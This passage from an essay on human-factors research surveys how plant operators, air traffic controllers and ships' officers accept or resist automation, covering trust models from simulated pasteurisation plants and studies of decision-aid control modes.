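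The plant's senior data analyst largely agreed. She thought the company needed better models before it worried about operators' skills, and complained of models that flag a process as needing attention but cannot show why. She wanted operators to be able to disagree with a model, and their disagreement to be used to improve it. A colleague said the team used to present a model and ask operators what they thought, but now first asked which production problems were hard to identify, and then whether a model could help.

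The people at the plant talked about screens, emails and unexplained alarms, where an academic might describe the unused tool as a failure of trust. This kind of mismatch may extend beyond the plant. *Human-Centricity in Industry 5.0* summarises a 2025 study in which Clemmensen, Moghaddam and Nørbjerg reviewed 60 papers on industrial systems with a human in the loop and interviewed experts from industry. They found systematic discrepancies between how researchers conceive of trust, oversight and control and how industrial experts experience them. The summary does not specify the discrepancies, and the experts were not necessarily operators, so the finding is more a reason for caution about the literature than evidence for any particular view of control rooms.

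The senior operator had mixed feelings about automation in general. Machines now counted the cells, which made the work lighter, but someone still had to install the probes and check that they measured correctly. The operator thought this added up to more work. The operator also thought that longer-serving colleagues had resisted some changes because the technology demanded more skill than they were used to, not because they feared for their jobs.

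### Who decides, who has power, and what operators perceive

Vegter and colleagues conclude that AI could affect workers in three ways. The first concerns who decides how a tool will be used. Companies decide people's duties while the tool is still in development, as the chemical plant did when it gave the model to the technologist. By the time operators see the tool, they may be able to comment on its interface but not its purpose.

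The second effect concerns power. The engineers interviewed found meaning in improving the plant, which often meant automating something operators did. At the chemical plant, they spoke of moving parts of the job "behind the wallpaper". One engineer said that only four or five of the 30 operators in a shift really understood the process, and the rest reasoned from experience. Another remark was that, in principle, operators at the control panel shouldn't change anything unless something stopped or became abnormal.

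That clearly describes the design that leaves people with only the hard cases. It is also hard to reconcile with the engineer's low opinion of operators' understanding. If most operators do reason from experience, a plant that gives them no experience of adjusting it takes away the one thing they have to reason with. Engineers benefit from that experience too. The same engineer valued operators' tinkering because it showed what to automate next.

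Operators in this plant did have an informal veto, at least over small things. An engineer had once proposed automating a list of about twenty checks that the panel operator usually wrote out. People were attached to the list, and the engineer, who found this funny, dropped the idea. Engineers needed management's support to change operators' work, but they also needed good relations with operators to try anything out. Still, operators could keep a checklist more easily than they could get a say in what the next control system would do.

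The third effect is on perception. Operators understood the process through a mixture of readings, equipment, rounds and experience. Vegter and colleagues argue that a tool which presents everything as data could change what operators notice and how they justify their decisions. They suggest that operators at the pharmaceutical plant rejected the tool partly because it took away their perception of the process. The quoted interview gives only limited support for this, because the senior operator's complaints were mostly practical and the regular monitoring system was still there. An extra screen that people can ignore is a much smaller change than the one Zuboff's mill workers went through, when screens replaced direct contact with the pulp.

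Comparing the two plants also cannot show what a tool changes, because they made different products and the researchers did not study either one both before and after a tool was introduced. The study is most convincing about how engineers and operators saw each other's work, but its claims about how AI will affect their relationship are predictions.

### Is it nostalgia?

These workers may, in part, miss the way things were or be protecting their position. Krebs writes that paper-makers felt competent and safe in mills where conditions were often neither safe nor healthy. His interviewees were not typical former mill workers, because they had kept working with old machines in a museum after most of the local industry had closed. They may have mourned the jobs and the community along with the skill. Computerisation also made mill work cleaner and safer. Reaching between hot cylinders taught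 workers a lot about paper, but few people would want to bring it back.

Status matters too. In her 1981 paper, Zuboff reported that some managers and professionals resisted computers because typing seemed beneath them or because they would lose their secretaries. Control-room operators probably have similar motives.

But a person's motive for a complaint doesn't settle whether it is true. An operator may resent a new sensor out of pride and still be right that it gives false readings. It is more practical to ask what would resolve the complaint. An operator who is simply nostalgic should miss the old work in general and not ask for anything new. The senior operator at the pharmaceutical plant was glad to stop counting cells and asked for more technology, specifically earlier alarms and a bigger screen.

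The mill workers who overlooked real faults because nothing appeared on the screen had not clung to the old methods, so nostalgia does not explain their case either. Their case suggests that losing direct contact with a process can do harm even when nobody complains about it, and perhaps does more harm in that situation.

Zuboff's 1981 paper describes a bank branch that installed a system to update accounts immediately. Its staff kept writing paper tickets despite management's objections. At first they called the tickets a backup. The operations manager then explained that people needed something they could put their hands on, and asked how else they could be sure the system was correct. The tickets gave the staff an independent record, without which they could only have checked the computer against itself. The habit looks like nostalgia, and the paper probably gave them some comfort too.

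The sceptic is probably right about part of what operators say, and about some operators more than others, but the interviews cannot show how much. A plant could learn more by testing the operators' specific claims. For instance, it could introduce a false sensor reading in an exercise and see whether operators who make rounds catch it sooner than those who stay at the screen.

### Safety and the worth of the job

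Some losses affect safety, some affect the worth of the job, and many affect both. A loss affects safety if it would matter even when the operator didn't mind it, and it affects the worth of the job if it would matter even in a plant where nothing ever went wrong. The entries below are judgments drawn from these cases, not measurements.

| What changes for the operator | Effect on safety | Effect on the worth of the job |
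|---|---|---|
| No direct contact with the process | Faulty readings are harder to catch | Less feel for the product, but often cleaner work |
| Less practice in adjusting it | Takeovers may go worse | Less skill to use and develop |
| Alarms that do not explain themselves | Operators may ignore a useful warning | Frustration |
| No say in new tools | Designers miss what operators know | Less recognition |
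| No more counting of cells | Small, if the automatic count is reliable | Probably a gain |
| No handwritten list of checks | Unknown | A loss to those attached to it |

The handwritten list is the hardest habit to classify. Writing down twenty values may make an operator think about each one, in which case replacing the list with a printout would save a few minutes but weaken situation awareness. Or it may be a ritual that people have grown fond of. The engineer assumed it was a ritual, and Vegter and colleagues did not test that assumption. Before removing a habit like this, a plant would do well to find out what operators notice while doing it.

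Whether operators find their jobs worthwhile may affect the plant's safety as well as their own satisfaction. Operators who withdraw because their judgment isn't wanted can stop looking for problems, as Zuboff saw. Workers can also falsify information that others depend on. In her 1981 paper, bill collectors entered fictitious data to keep up with a system that had taken control of their work, and their managers saw high productivity that the revenues did not match. False entries in a plant's maintenance log could do far more damage.

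Vegter and colleagues also note that many factories have struggled to find and keep workers, and connect this with the philosopher Michael Sandel's argument that people want recognition for what they help to produce. A job spent sitting at a panel without touching anything may not attract the kind of person a plant would want in an emergency. This is plausible, though their study did not examine recruitment.

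Meaningful work has value beyond its contribution to safety, which is all these arguments consider. In the literature Vegter and colleagues draw on, using and developing a skill is part of what makes work meaningful in itself. Operators work eight-hour shifts in these rooms, including nights and weekends, for much of their working lives. If automation makes those hours uninteresting, operators have lost something even if the plant never has an accident.

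A company may still decide to accept the loss. Replacing a dangerous task that workers enjoyed with a dull one that cannot injure them is often the right choice. But the company should then treat the dullness as a drawback and ask what it can offer workers in return, such as a real part in designing the next system. Fixing the safety problem will not by itself make up for the dullness. A second moisture sensor, for example, might catch a faulty reading better than any paper-maker's hand, but it would leave the operator with even less to do.

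## Air traffic controllers and ships' officers

Air traffic controllers and ships' officers do not run industrial plants, so their opinions are only indirect evidence about the people who do. They are worth studying because researchers have tried to find the point at which controllers start rejecting automation, which the studies of grids, mills and process plants did not attempt. More recently, ships' officers have evaluated an AI collision-avoidance assistant.

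A controller is responsible for a block of airspace, called a sector, and has to keep the aircraft in it a safe distance apart, typically five nautical miles at high altitude. Two aircraft on course to pass closer than that are in conflict. The controller resolves the conflict by telling a pilot to change heading, height or speed. Software already warns of conflicts, but the controller decides what to do about them.

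Air traffic controllers who object to automatic conflict resolution are objecting to a step that most plants took long ago, when control loops took over the equivalent work of adjusting valves from operators. The two groups may therefore set different limits on automation, even if their reasons are the same.

### The tipping point

Earlier research had suggested that people accept automation if they trust it and are satisfied with their jobs. Bekier tested this on controllers in a doctoral thesis from the University of New South Wales, *Automation acceptance in air traffic management*. An online survey, published in 2011, described two hypothetical tools that would help make controllers' decisions. Trust, age, job satisfaction and similar factors explained only 4% to 7% of the variation in controllers' willingness to accept the tools.

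Knowing a controller's trust, age and job satisfaction would reduce the typical error in predicting their willingness by only 2% to 4%, compared with guessing the group average for everyone. The factors that helped also differed between the two tools, so a manager could not use them as a general test of who will resist.

In the survey, controllers stopped accepting automation where it took the decision away from them, a threshold Bekier calls the tipping point. A controller might welcome a program that points out a conflict, or even suggests a new heading, but object to one that chooses the heading.

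Bekier later tested non-controllers under various levels of automation and found the tipping point at the same level. Professional pride and long experience are therefore less likely to explain the threshold, since these participants had neither. Similarly, the AI users whom Wheeler and colleagues surveyed often wanted a person to have the final say.

In a separate survey, Langford, Kille and colleagues (2022) asked current and former Australian controllers which tools they considered useful and how far automation should go. Controllers were more likely to accept tools that assisted them than tools that took over their decisions and authority. This supports the general pattern, but lower acceptance is not the same as rejection, so the result is consistent with either a gradual decline in acceptance or a sharp tipping point.

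Trust may predict so little because controllers don't trust or distrust automation as a whole. For *Trust & Air Traffic Control*, Procter and Rouncefield (2026) observed work in two British operations rooms and interviewed controllers there. The controllers could not handle current traffic without their tools, but they did not simply follow them. They learned from experience and from colleagues which unusual situations called for a check, and when in doubt they compared one tool's output with another's. They are trained never to rely solely on tools when making a decision.

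This is close to calibrated trust, and a general question about trusting automation would not measure most of it. A controller can also trust a conflict warning completely but not want the program to act on it. People's confidence in their own ability may also matter, an idea researchers have tested with a simulated pasteurisation plant.

Controllers may also care about making decisions themselves because it is a large part of what makes the job worth doing. Aviation Today's *How Increasing Levels of Automation Impact Air Traffic Controllers* (2022) describes research by Michèle Rieth, who found that controllers most need to feel competent, to have control over decisions, and to feel connected to other people. A program that decides for them reduces their control and gives them fewer chances to feel competent.

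In *User experiences and expectations towards automation and safety in air traffic control*, controllers who answered a questionnaire expected automation and workload to increase, and safety and situation awareness to decrease. They stressed that they did not want to become the automation's backup, which is roughly the role a controller would have beyond the tipping point.

### What 20 controllers wanted to keep

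Since trust and job satisfaction had explained so little, Bekier, Molesworth and Williamson (2011) interviewed 20 controllers for *Why Air Traffic Controllers Accept or Refuse Automated Technology* to look for better explanations. All were volunteers from one European air navigation provider, with 15 years' experience on average. Each interview took about half an hour and covered six open questions about their work, their current tools and the tools they would like.

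Interviewees could give several answers, so the results count answers rather than people. Of 39 answers about what motivated them, 15 were about radar work, including 6 about detecting and resolving conflicts, and another 9 were about the challenge. Of 24 answers about what they disliked, 9 were "no traffic" and 2 were monotonous or repetitive tasks. In 6, interviewees said they disliked nothing.

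Bekier and colleagues conclude that controllers want automation to remove boring, standardised tasks so they can concentrate on conflicts. They suggest that controllers would more readily support automating flight data and routine hand-offs between sectors than automating conflict resolution.

Utility operators reportedly prefer this same division of labour, but the interviews suggest that controllers have a motive other than caution. They seem to want to keep conflict resolution at least partly because they enjoy it. Safety came up only once among the 39 answers about motivation, although most interviewees named safety or separation as their most important task.

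Controllers also dislike empty skies. If a program resolved every conflict, they might be as bored with a busy sector as with an empty one. Automating the dull tasks would make the job more interesting only until the interesting tasks were automated too.

Many of the interviewees' comments about tools were more mundane. Of 31 complaints about existing tools, 14 were about ease of use and only 6 were about quality problems such as inaccuracy and false alarms. Ease of use also accounted for 27 of the 51 features the interviewees would insist on in a new system. Like the grid operators, controllers had practical objections that better design might meet. But ease of use, usefulness and quality explained very little when Bekier tested them as predictors among people who were not controllers.

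When asked in the last question whether automation could perform their core tasks better than people, all 20 controllers said no. This is the most striking result but also the weakest, because, as Bekier and colleagues concede, the question was leading and the answers were therefore somewhat predictable.

It also asked what automation could do "today", in 2011, for the tasks that each interviewee had just called the most important. "No" may have been the correct answer then. We therefore can't tell from the answers whether controllers would hand over the task to a program that had proved better than them, which is the harder test of whether they object to losing control or only to poor automation.

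### Whether familiarity helps

A later experiment on the tipping point found that people were less willing to accept higher levels of automation after working with it. Forty people trained on a computer-based air traffic control program and then completed two exercises, one with automated help and one without, in an order that varied between participants. The result gives a reason to doubt that people will accept automation once they get used to it, as managers often hope.

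Familiarity therefore does not always reduce resistance, because people who use a tool may find that it works less well than they expected. Bekier and colleagues describe an earlier simulation with uncrewed aircraft in which acceptance dropped sharply as a decision aid became less accurate and its users noticed the mistakes. When a tool is unreliable, lower acceptance after use is a sign that users' trust is coming closer to matching its reliability, and a manager who reversed the drop would make operations less safe.

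People might also turn against more automation for reasons unrelated to mistakes. Someone who spends an exercise watching a program work may find it dull, or may realise for the first time how much a higher level of automation would take away.

The experiment involved a short exposure in a laboratory, so months of good experience could still raise acceptance. But it does mean that a company should not assume early resistance will pass. It would do better to find out what people disliked when they tried the tool.

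### Advice that interrupts a plan

Some designers have tried to avoid the tipping point with adaptive support, which gives people more help only when they seem to need it. IJtsma, Borst and colleagues tested such a program at Delft University of Technology in *Evaluation of a Decision-Based Invocation Strategy for Adaptive Support* (2022). It checked for "self-complicating" decisions, which solve one conflict but create another.

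Because a new conflict is sometimes unavoidable, the program compared each instruction with four alternatives, turning either aircraft left or right, and counted the instruction against the controller only if it did worse than the best of them. Once a set number had been counted, the program began proposing its own solutions for the next 30 seconds. The controller had 15 seconds to accept or reject each proposal before the program carried it out.

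Eighteen students and staff took part, none of them professional controllers, and the researchers excluded two for poor performance. Participants handled the same traffic four times, but the researchers rotated the map to disguise this. In three runs the program stepped in after the participant made one, two or three decisions that complicated their own task, and in the fourth it never stepped in.

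More intervention made the traffic safer. When the program stepped in after a single bad decision, it was active 24% of the time, and participants created significantly fewer new conflicts than they did without help. They also received fewer urgent warnings than in any other run.

The participants' overall workload did not fall, however. They reported slightly less mental demand but more effort and frustration. IJtsma and colleagues conclude that more intervention raised frustration and lowered acceptance, but neither change was statistically significant, and participants still accepted about 85% of the proposals. These results are weak evidence that people resent being helped too often.

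In their comments, participants often complained that the program interfered with their own plans because it treated every instruction as final. A controller might turn aircraft A to avoid B, knowing that the new course would bring A too close to C in four minutes but planning to turn A back after two. The program would classify the first turn as a mistake and propose something else. The controller would then have to drop a workable plan or spend time rejecting the advice.

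It is unclear who was right in these disagreements. Running on its own, the program created three new conflicts. People working with the most active version created eight on average, and IJtsma and colleagues attribute most of the difference to rejected advice. Two aircraft came too close only once, also after a participant had rejected a proposal. But a single incident proves little, and the count of eight exaggerates the harm because it includes conflicts that participants created on purpose and meant to resolve later.

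The trial therefore suggests that people can lose some safety by insisting on their own decisions, though it cannot show how much professionals would lose. IJtsma and colleagues expect professionals to be more frustrated than students, because professionals plan further ahead. They suggest that programs should instead help controllers see how the traffic fits together and leave the decisions to controllers, or let them choose how much help they want. Either design would keep automation on the side of the tipping point that controllers accept.

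Designers could also try to make a program solve conflicts the way its user does. TU Delft's *MUFASA 2* describes a test in which the suggested solutions were replays of controllers' own earlier decisions. Controllers rejected 61 of the 256, or 23.8%. They may have rejected some because a machine suggested them, but people also solve the same problem differently on different days. To separate these explanations, researchers would need to know how often the same controllers repeat a solution without advice.

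### Who holds each task

CODA (Controller Adaptive Digital Assistant), a European research project, tries to settle in advance which tasks belong to the controller and which to the assistant. *Eliciting operational requirements for transparent adaptive automation strategies in air traffic control* (Veyrié, Kebir and colleagues, 2026) sets out the project's rules. The assistant can manage only minor tasks, such as a routine change to the code that identifies an aircraft on radar, and may never take over the job of keeping aircraft apart.

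Within that limit, it has three modes:

| Mode | What the assistant does | If the controller does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | Monitors and informs | The controller keeps the task |
| Proactive-Light | Recommends taking over a task | The controller keeps the task |
| Proactive-Strong | Announces that it is taking over a task | The assistant gets the task |

Proactive-Light keeps the controller in the loop, while Proactive-Strong puts the controller on the loop, where they can veto the transfer of a task. The screen shows who holds each task at any moment, so nobody has to guess whether a task was transferred when the controller did not respond.

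The assistant may do the same kind of task in some situations but not in others. It may help with a speed change that smooths the flow of traffic, but not with one that keeps two aircraft apart. It may not take over any task for a flight that might be in conflict. These rules refine the idea of the tipping point by separating decisions that controllers might give up from those they would insist on keeping.

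The assistant sets its mode based on three factors: traffic, the controller's task load and the controller's mental state. Each is rated low, medium or high (1, 2 or 3), once for the present and once as a prediction for the near future. The assistant takes a weighted average of the two ratings for each factor, then uses the highest of the three averages. With equal weights, traffic that is medium now but predicted to become high would score 2.5.

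If the result stays above a threshold for long enough, the assistant moves up a mode. It moves back down at a lower threshold, which stops it from switching back and forth. The mental-state score comes from sensors that monitor signs such as fatigue and stress. If that score is missing or unreliable, the assistant may not use Proactive-Strong.

Under this design, the assistant takes the most initiative when the controller is busiest or most tired, which is also when the controller is least likely to notice a message and veto it in time. The prototype allowed 5 seconds for a veto. Two experienced controllers who reviewed it in the last of three workshops said this was much too short, and that 10 seconds would be better and 15 better still. They also wanted to be able to take back any task the assistant had not yet started.

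Veyrié and colleagues turned both requests into design requirements. Once the assistant has started a task, taking the task back no longer undoes anything, so the controller has to correct the result in the usual way. The controllers also asked to see mode changes about five or six minutes ahead, because they plan that far in advance. In terms of meaningful control, the veto gave the controllers authority, but they complained about time and information.

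They also worried about losing skill, and recommended moderate use of the assistant. According to Procter and Rouncefield, British controllers already have to spend at least 14 hours a month controlling traffic to remain qualified, which keeps them in practice. The rule would protect their skills much less if an AI system controlled the sector and hours spent supervising it still counted. Procter and Rouncefield therefore suggest rotating roles and continuing hands-on work.

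An industrial plant could copy CODA's rules more easily than CODA's sensors. It could write down, for each task, who holds it, what happens if the operator does nothing, how long the operator has to object, and when it is too late to take the task back. But there is little evidence that such rules work. Veyrié and colleagues describe what controllers asked for in workshops but do not measure whether the design improves safety or workload. The eight participants were experienced controllers, all instructors at one French civil aviation school, and only two attended the last workshop. They may also be more open to automation than their colleagues.

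### Ships' officers and an assistant that was always right

The officer of the watch on a ship's bridge has a task similar to a controller's, but steers one vessel and must avoid the others. For *Understanding Operator Attitudes Toward AI-Supported Decision Making in Maritime Operations*, Jirak, Van Rooy and Saroukanoff (2026) surveyed students and former students of the Antwerp Maritime Academy between December 2025 and April 2026. Of the 166 people who opened the survey, 66 completed it. About half of those 66 were captains or officers of the watch, and 31 had more than six years at sea.

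Respondents looked at charts and radar images of a ship approaching others and described what they would do. They then saw the images again with the output of an AI "maritime assistant", which showed its decision and how much the ship's speed and rudder had influenced that decision. One scenario was straightforward, and the other was more ambiguous, with four more vessels, a fishing boat and a buoy nearby.

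The respondents were not afraid of technology. They typically answered 2 on a scale from 1 to 5, where 5 meant strong agreement with statements such as "I am not a technology person". They tended to disagree that the assistant was deceptive or suspicious, but neither agreed nor disagreed that it deserved confidence. Their trust in it was about the same in both scenarios.

Older and more experienced respondents did not differ significantly from the others in either anxiety or trust. Age groups came closest to a significant difference in their trust in the ambiguous scenario (p = 0.062, just above the usual cut-off of 0.05). With only 10 to 19 people in each age group, the survey could easily have missed a real difference. Jirak and colleagues acknowledge this, but they also advise against using age as a stand-in for openness to technology. The survey of controllers gives that advice some support,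 since age was among the factors that explained little there.

Respondents expressed more worry in their written comments than in their ratings. Some feared that officers would stop thinking for themselves, or that junior officers would no longer learn to judge traffic. Others mentioned faulty sensors, jammed satellite signals and too many alarms. But one respondent thought the assistant would give young officers confidence in choosing the safest course.

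Both effects could happen to the same person. A new officer may gain confidence by making a decision before checking it against the assistant, but may never learn to decide if they ask the assistant first. This order could matter more than whether the ship has an assistant, though the survey did not test this.

The assistant in the survey was also never wrong, because the researchers prepared its output by hand to match the correct decision. Respondents' ratings therefore cannot show whether their trust was calibrated, which would mean relying on good advice and rejecting bad advice.

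Most respondents said the assistant had not changed what they intended to do, but this means little because their own decisions were generally right already. The static images also removed the time pressure of a real bridge, where an officer has to keep watching the sea while reading the screen.

Finally, the assistant only gave advice, so the survey did not cover the level of automation at which controllers' acceptance fell. Officers who are comfortable with a program that recommends a turn might be less comfortable with one that makes the turn unless they object within 15 seconds.

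## The simulated pasteurisation plant

Surveys and interviews show whether people say they would accept automation. In a working plant, operators accept or reject it by leaving a controller on automatic or switching it to manual. John Lee and Neville Moray studied that choice in the early 1990s with a computer simulation of a plant that pasteurises orange juice. They could introduce faults, watch how people responded, and ask how much they trusted the machine.

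### Two pumps and a heater

A pasteurisation plant has to heat a liquid enough to make it safe to drink, but not so much that it burns. *A Study on Human Trust in Machine under Supervisory Control* (Jieun Lee, 2020) describes a version of the simulation that uses milk. Milk between 70 and 85 °C flows on to the output vat. Colder milk returns to the start, and hotter milk goes to waste.

Participants in the 1992 experiment ran two pumps and a heater, and could set each to manual or automatic (*Toward quantifying trust dynamics*, 2021). They rated their trust from 1 to 10 after each of 60 trials over three days (Rodriguez Rodriguez, Bustamante Orellana and colleagues, *A review of mathematical models of human trust in automation*, 2023). Trust here means expecting the automation to help you reach your goal when it might not.

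John Lee (1992), in *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, a doctoral thesis, describes four experiments with the plant. The first showed that a fault affected trust over several trials, even if the fault itself was brief. Lee and Moray described this with an equation:

T(t) = φ₁T(t−1) + A₁P(t) + A₁φ₂P(t−1) + A₂F(t) + A₂φ₃F(t−1) + a(t)

T(t) is trust during trial t, P is the plant's performance (output divided by input), and F represents a fault. A₁ and A₂ are the weights people give to performance and faults. The φ terms determine how much the previous trial still matters, and a(t) is random variation. A person's trust therefore depends on how the plant is doing now, how it did in the previous trial, and how much they trusted it then.

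The equation predicts how much someone trusts the controllers, but Lee and Moray needed a second rating to predict whether that person would use them.

### Trust minus self-confidence

The second rating was self-confidence, a person's confidence in their ability to control the plant by hand. Lee and Moray's 1994 model relates the use of automatic control to the difference between trust and self-confidence. It also includes the person's previous use of automatic control and a constant individual bias, since some people use automation more than others who give the same ratings. In John Lee's thesis, this kind of model accounted for 60.9% to 86.5% of the variation in use of the three automatic controllers.

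Gao and Lee (2006), in *Extending the Decision Field Theory to Model Operators' Reliance on Automation*, turned the idea into a step-by-step account of the decision. Without the random variation, their equations are:

Trust now = (1 − s) × previous trust + s × belief about the automation's ability

Self-confidence now = (1 − s) × previous self-confidence + s × belief about one's own ability

Preference = trust − self-confidence

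The number s, between 0 and 1, determines how quickly each attitude adjusts to what the person believes. A threshold adds a second kind of inertia. Someone using automatic control switches to manual only when the preference falls below minus the threshold, and switches back only when it rises above the threshold.

Suppose an operator rates the automation's ability at 8 out of 10 and their own at 6. A fault then reduces the first figure to 2 for two trials, after which an engineer repairs it. The operator sees the automation running at the start of every trial and so knows its condition. With s at 0.5, the value Gao and Lee used, and an invented threshold of 1.5, the ratings develop like this:

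| Trial | Automation | Trust | Self-confidence | Preference | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Working | 8.0 | 6.0 | +2.0 | Automatic |
| 1 | Faulty | 5.0 | 6.0 | −1.0 | Automatic |
| 2 | Faulty | 3.5 | 6.0 | −2.5 | Manual |
| 3 | Repaired | 5.8 | 6.0 | −0.2 | Manual |
| 4 | Working | 6.9 | 6.0 | +0.9 | Manual |
| 5 | Working | 7.4 | 6.0 | +1.4 | Manual |
| 6 | Working | 7.7 | 6.0 | +1.7 | Automatic |

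The operator keeps using the faulty automation for one trial too many, then leaves it off for three trials after it has been repaired. In trials 4 and 5, the operator trusts the automation more than their own control but still runs the plant by hand. A manager who saw only those two trials might think the operator was being stubborn.

An operator can also think well of automation and never use it, because the choice depends on how their trust in it compares with their self-confidence. Someone whose trust is 7 and whose self-confidence is 9 has a preference of −2 and will choose manual control. Some of the Nordic grid operators who expected automation to make them more efficient but weren't optimistic about it may have been making a similar comparison, although nobody asked them to rate their own ability.

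Trust can also fall while the plant is running well. In two experiments on a similar plant, reported in *Trust in automation. Part II* (1996), Bonnie Muir and Moray found that any sign of incompetence in the automation reduced trust, even if it had no effect on the plant's overall performance. People used the automation when they trusted it and took manual control when they didn't. An operator who sees a pump behave oddly may therefore take manual control of it even though production hasn't suffered.

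### How well the model holds up

The 60.9% to 86.5% range is less impressive than it looks, because the model includes previous use. If someone runs the heater automatically in nearly every trial, their last choice will predict their next one well, whatever they think of the heater. The timing of the ratings is also a problem, because people who have just switched off a pump may give it a low trust rating partly to justify the decision.

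Even so, the model explained far more than trust and similar factors did in Bekier's survey of air traffic controllers. The two results are compatible because Bekier compared different people's willingness to accept imagined tools, whereas Lee followed the same people as they used real controls and saw those controls fail. Trust may be a good guide to when a particular person will switch automation off, even if it is a poor guide to who will accept it in general.

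Gao and Lee compared their version of the model with data from 24 people who had run a later simulated juice plant in four-minute trials. The model accounted for 74% to 79% of the variation in the data, depending on the experimental condition. This was not an independent test, because they chose some of the model's settings to fit the same data.

In one condition, removing the threshold from the model reduced its fit from 79% to 6%, because participants usually spent a whole trial in one mode and the model now switched constantly. Removing the inertia in trust and self-confidence instead reduced the fit only to 77%. People's reluctance to switch therefore mattered much more in that condition than any delay in changing their minds.

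Some of these 24 people heard a continuous sound linked to the state of the plant, while others heard unrelated noise. Trust was better calibrated among those who heard the linked sound, and it responded faster to a fault in the automation. The paper-makers at Frogmore Mill had listened to their suction boxes for much the same reason. The experiment suggests that a plant could help operators make better decisions about when to take over by giving them better information, without trying to make them more or less trusting.

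Later experiments give mixed support to the idea that self-confidence matters. In *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use*, Patton (2023) found across three experiments that perceived workload and the difference between trust and self-confidence both influenced whether people used automation. Drzakowski asked 253 undergraduates to look for guns and knives in X-ray images of luggage, with an automatic screener available. Trust affected whether they used the screener, but belief in their own ability did not.

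Jieun Lee's repeat of the 1996 work also shows how much individual habits matter. Twelve male students in Japan completed at least eight training sessions each, then ran nine versions of the milk plant. The pump delivered exactly the amount set, 10% too much, or a randomly varying amount, and its display could be wrong in similar ways. Participants' trust ratings averaged 83 out of 100 with an accurate display and 75 with a randomly wrong one.

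Three students let the plant crash, so Lee left them out of the analysis. Of the other nine, three used only manual control of the pump and three used only automatic control. Because these six never switched, changes in trust cannot explain their choices. Across all nine, trust and use of the automatic pump had a correlation of 0.31, so differences in trust accounted for only about 10% of the differences in use.

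Later studies have not replicated a well-known result from 1996. Muir and Moray reported that people's trust in a machine rested first on faith that it would cope with future situations, then on its dependability, and finally on its predictability. Jieun Lee found that dependability was the best predictor throughout. Long, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Does automation trust evolve from a leap of faith?*, could not reproduce the original order in two further experiments either. These failures do not affect the comparison between trust and self-confidence, which does not depend on that order.

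### Students in place of operators

Papers about the pasteuriser often call the participants "operators", which can make the experiments sound closer to control-room work than they were. Students can reasonably stand in for operators in studies of how people react to a fault they have just seen. The non-controllers in Bekier's study also had the same tipping point as the professionals.

Students are much less suitable for estimating how often real operators would take over. An operator with 20 years in a plant has far more reason for self-confidence than a student after eight training sessions. Faults are also much more common in the laboratory. In the data Gao and Lee used, 10 of the 16 trials on each of the last two days contained a fault. People who see a fault every few minutes can keep adjusting their trust, but an operator may go months without a serious failure and have to judge the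 automation from routine operation.

Students also have little to lose, because burning simulated juice does not injure anyone, end their careers or lead to an investigation.

### Blame, job security and pride

The model has no separate term for these concerns. If it were fitted to data from a real plant, their effects would probably be included in the individual bias. In his third experiment, John Lee found that this bias corresponded to people's general attitudes towards automation. But researchers cannot tell from the bias alone why someone uses automation less than their ratings predict.

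Fear of blame could push an operator towards either automatic or manual control. An operator who expects to be held responsible for anything that goes wrong in manual mode may leave the automatic controller on despite doubting it. Another, who remembers how the operators at Three Mile Island were treated, may expect blame in either mode and prefer to control the plant themselves. Two operators with the same trust in the automation and the same self-confidence could therefore make opposite choices because their companies investigate accidents differently.

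Job security and pride could also lead people to choose manual control. An operator might switch off a good automatic controller to show that the plant still needs a person, or because running the plant is the enjoyable part of the job, as resolving conflicts was for some air traffic controllers. More trust might not change what these operators do, because they may already trust the machine completely.

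### When nobody runs the plant by hand

People can usually learn how good they are at manual control only by doing it, and Gao and Lee build this into their model. While the automation is on, an operator gets no new information about their own ability, and their belief about it drifts back towards what they believed at the start. Their self-confidence is then based on that earlier belief.

Suppose lack of practice reduces an operator's real ability from 6 to 3, and a fault later reduces the automation's ability from 8 to 4. Before the loss of practice, taking over would have improved control of the plant from 4 to 6. Now there are two possibilities, using the same threshold of 1.5 as before and allowing trust time to settle at 4:

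- If self-confidence has fallen to 3 along with ability, the preference is +1 and the operator leaves the faulty automation on. This is the better choice, but only because the alternative is worse.
- If self-confidence is still 6, the preference is −2. The operator takes over and controls the plant less well than the faulty automation did.

The first operator would probably worry about losing control, and would be right to, while the second might not worry at all. A plant therefore has to test whether its operators can take over, because their confidence doesn't show that they can. A fall in confidence may still be a useful warning if it reflects a real loss of skill.

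Confidence can also change when ability has not. *Authorship Drift* (2026) followed people as they wrote with the help of a language model. From one turn to the next, their confidence in their own ability tended to fall and their trust in the model to rise. Either change would increase the preference for automation. Their ability to write would not have declined in a single session, so the fall in confidence must have had another cause, perhaps comparison with the model. Writing is very different from controlling a plant, but operators who spend years watching a good automatic controller could similarly come to doubt themselves.

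### Forecasts that people could adjust

If people dislike having no control, a small amount may be enough to change their minds. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey tested this with forecasts in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2016). Participants estimated real high-school students' percentile ranks on a standardised maths test from nine facts about each student, and earned more for accurate answers. They could use a statistical model's forecasts, which they knew were off by 17.5 percentiles on average.

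In the first study, with 288 people, only 32% chose the model when they had to accept its forecasts unchanged. This rose to 76% when they could adjust each forecast by up to 10 percentiles, and to 73% when they could overrule 10 of the 20 forecasts.

The second study varied the size of the permitted adjustment among 816 people recruited online:

| Largest adjustment allowed | Chose the model | Average adjustment by those who chose it |
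|---|---|---|
| None | 47% | None |
| 2 percentiles | 68% | 1.33 |
| 5 percentiles | 71% | 2.61 |
| 10 percentiles | 71% | 5.00 |

The differences between the three adjustable versions were not statistically significant. Yet an allowance of 2 percentiles could reduce the average error only from 17.5 to 15.5, even for someone who always adjusted in the right direction. The chance of a better score seems too small to explain a rise from 47% to 68%. Dietvorst and colleagues conclude that people wanted some control over the result and cared much less about how much they had.

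In the third study, 818 people made ten forecasts under an assigned rule, saw how they had done, and then chose a method for ten more. Those who could adjust the model's forecasts by up to 10 percentiles were as satisfied as those who could adjust them freely. In the second round, people who chose the limited adjustment were wrong by 17.9 percentiles on average, compared with 20.3 for those who adjusted freely and 24.5 for those who relied on themselves. People who used the model unchanged were wrong by 18.2 percentiles, which was not significantly different from the average error with limited adjustment.

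Being able to adjust the model also made people think better of it. In the second round, 30% of those who had been able to adjust it chose to use it unchanged, compared with 12% of those who had not. Part of this gap may exist because the people who couldn't adjust the model had made no forecasts of their own in the first round, so they had not seen their own mistakes.

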